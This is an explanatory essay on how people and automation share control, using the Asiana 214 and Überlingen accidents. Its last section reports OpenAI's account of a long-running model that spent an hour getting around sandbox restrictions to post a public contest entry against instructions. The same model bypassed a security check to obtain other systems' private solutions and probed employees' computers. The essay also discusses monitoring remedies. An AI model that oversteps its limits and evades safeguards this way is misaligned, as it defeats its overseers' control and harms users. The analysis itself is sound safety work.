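Go-arounds have continued to cause problems. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, studied several that went wrong and found that crews had overlooked what the autopilot or stabiliser was doing, had difficulty reading the mode display, or engaged the wrong mode.

### San Francisco: who was controlling the speed?

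After an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco in July 2013, Woods told Claims Journal (2014) that misunderstood automation was "an old story". In this case the crew and the automation had the same target, an approach speed of 137 knots, rather than opposite goals. The crew relied on the automation to maintain that speed, but the automation required them to do it.

The captain flying Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing. According to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the aircraft was too high and the crew needed to descend quickly.

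1. The captain selected a mode that flies to whatever altitude the crew have set. They had set one above the aircraft, so it started to climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. The automatic throttle responded by changing to "hold", a mode in which it leaves the thrust to the pilot. The word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot, and none of the three noticed.
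4. The speed fell below 137 knots, and nobody added thrust until the aircraft was under 100 feet, too low to recover.

Three of the 291 passengers died.

Roger Cox, one of the NTSB's investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots told investigators they had expected the automatic throttle to engage and maintain the speed. The 777 has a feature that engages the throttle when the aircraft is too slow, but it doesn't work in hold mode. Boeing had designed hold mode to give pilots more control over thrust, so the automation was working as intended.

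The machine signaled that it was handing over control of the speed, as Klein and colleagues would want from a partner, but it did not require anyone to acknowledge the signal. The crew was in the first of Clark and Brennan's listener states, in which the listener does not notice that anyone spoke. A spoken alert that a pilot had to confirm would have made the handover harder to miss, although pilots who had to confirm every mode change would probably start doing so out of habit.

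The crew also nearly restored speed control without meaning to. The throttle would have returned to its speed mode if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation, the pilots switched off each flight director but never had both off at once.

### The danger of hindsight

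After the speed dropped below 137 knots, 28 seconds passed before anyone advanced the throttles. Cox finds it hard to understand why nobody acted sooner, given that the sky was clear and several instruments showed the aircraft getting low and slow.

That time looks long to anyone who knows how the flight ended. At 500 feet, where the airline required a stable approach, the crew had mixed evidence. The speed had just reached the correct value and the aircraft was only slightly above its path, but the thrust was at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. Readers of an accident report know to look at the thrust and descent rate, while a crew who trusted the throttle had less reason to do so.

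Their mistake was also common. Many of the 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know that the throttle could become dormant. FlightGlobal reports that a government test pilot flying the 787, which has a similar system, had not understood it either, and that the head of training at a large 777 operator thought few crews knew. One Asiana instructor had experienced the problem and warned his students about it, including the captain who later crashed, but the airline never added the warning to its manuals. According to UPI's news report *NTSB* (2013), the captain said he had not been very confident in his knowledge of the system and felt he should study more.

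The monitoring was still inadequate, and the NTSB counted it and the late go-around among the probable causes. It listed fatigue, the complexity of the automation, and inadequate documentation and training as contributing factors. The NTSB made 27 recommendations, including two to Boeing and four to Asiana. In one, it asked Asiana, which had told pilots to use as much automation as possible, to make room for manual flying in training and regular service. American regulators had also begun to encourage more manual flying in 2013 because of a broader concern that pilots relied too much on automation.

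### Überlingen: two sources of orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at the same height over southern Germany. One controller in Zürich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby traffic and, if a collision seems likely, issues an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

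TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend at about the same time. They followed the controller's instruction while the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The people and machines involved had the same goal but different information. The controller had no display of the TCAS orders and could learn of them only if a crew told him by radio. TCAS had no information about his instruction. The Tupolev's crew had both orders, and the transcript in the German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) shows that they noticed the contradiction. One of them said that the system "says 'climb'", and another that the controller was guiding them down. Eight seconds before the collision,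 TCAS issued an order to climb faster.

In the Ueberlingen collision, the boundary between the controller's authority and the machine's was unclear. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found the international rules on responding to TCAS ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The article quotes the BFU's explanation that TCAS allows only one procedure, which is to follow its order even against a controller's instructions. This is because TCAS gives the two crews paired orders, so if one crew follows its order and the other does the opposite, the first crew's correct response takes it towards the danger.

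Since then, international rules have explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. A later version of the TCAS software is also better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way. The rule settles in advance which instruction to follow, a question that two crews and a controller could not have discussed in under a minute. The rule would have helped even if none of them had known more about the situation.

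The BFU also criticised the Tupolev's crew and the Swiss air traffic service, Skyguide, which had left the controller on duty alone. In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, Chris Johnson (2004) built a separate timeline from the viewpoint of each crew and of the controller. This helps guard against hindsight, because a single combined timeline gives the reader information that nobody had that night.

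### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

In all three accidents, the machines did what their designers had specified. Some reports about AI agents in 2026 describe a different problem, in which an agent worked around a limit it mentioned in its own reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company made available to some of its staff. In one test, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the contest's instructions, and spent about an hour finding a way around the test environment's restrictions, which were supposed to block outside access.

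The conflicting instructions resemble the conflicting orders at Überlingen. An agent could have misjudged which instruction took priority, and telling it plainly that OpenAI's overrode the contest's might have prevented that mistake. But the agent also spent an hour getting past the block, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding because the block was a sign that it lacked permission. Earlier models had given up on the public submission at this point. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already used its method in theirs.

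In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but instead tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security check blocked its first attempt. The model then bypassed the check and described doing this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so telling it about the check more clearly would not have helped.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their limits. An agent may therefore exceed a limit for at least three reasons, which need different remedies.

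| Why the agent crossed the limit | What would suggest this | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood its scope | It describes its permissions wrongly | Clearer instructions, a stated order of priority, a chance to ask |
| It lost the instruction | It described the limit correctly early on but not later | Repeating the instruction, training on long tasks |
| It had the instruction and did not follow it | It describes the limit correctly and crosses it anyway | Limits enforced from outside, monitoring, different training, a way to stop it |

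Better shared understanding addresses misunderstandings, and a reminder may restore an instruction that the agent has lost. Neither solves the problem when an agent has the instruction and does not follow it. Explaining the limit in more detail could even show such an agent what it has to get around.

It can be hard to tell which reason applies. Asking an agent about its permissions just before a risky step may remind it of a limit it had lost track of, so its behaviour afterwards won't show what it would have done unprompted. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its choice. The contest case probably involved more than one reason.

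OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence produces a result the user would never have approved. Yan's experiment showed that people who judge actions one at a time let much overreach through. If the monitor detects that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Klein and colleagues wanted something outside a machine's own software to enforce its limits. The contest case suggests that such agents do need outside enforcement, but that a single barrier isn't enough.

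When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of these, the model found that something it had been using was missing and started exploring other computers without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees. It may have misunderstood its scope. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

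This account comes from the developer, OpenAI, and covers only incidents that it detected and chose to publish. OpenAI does not report how many runs there were or how many ended in such behaviour, so readers cannot work out a rate, and outsiders cannot check how it judged severity. The account is still good evidence that an agent can evade a limit while describing what it is doing, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure in its own product.

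The reason an agent crosses its limits also matters when a developer decides whether to release it. Suppose a model often exceeds its authority in internal tests. If it mostly misreads what it is allowed to do, clearer instructions and more chances to ask might make it fit for release. If it describes its limits correctly and crosses them anyway, the developer needs to change the model or restrict what it can access.
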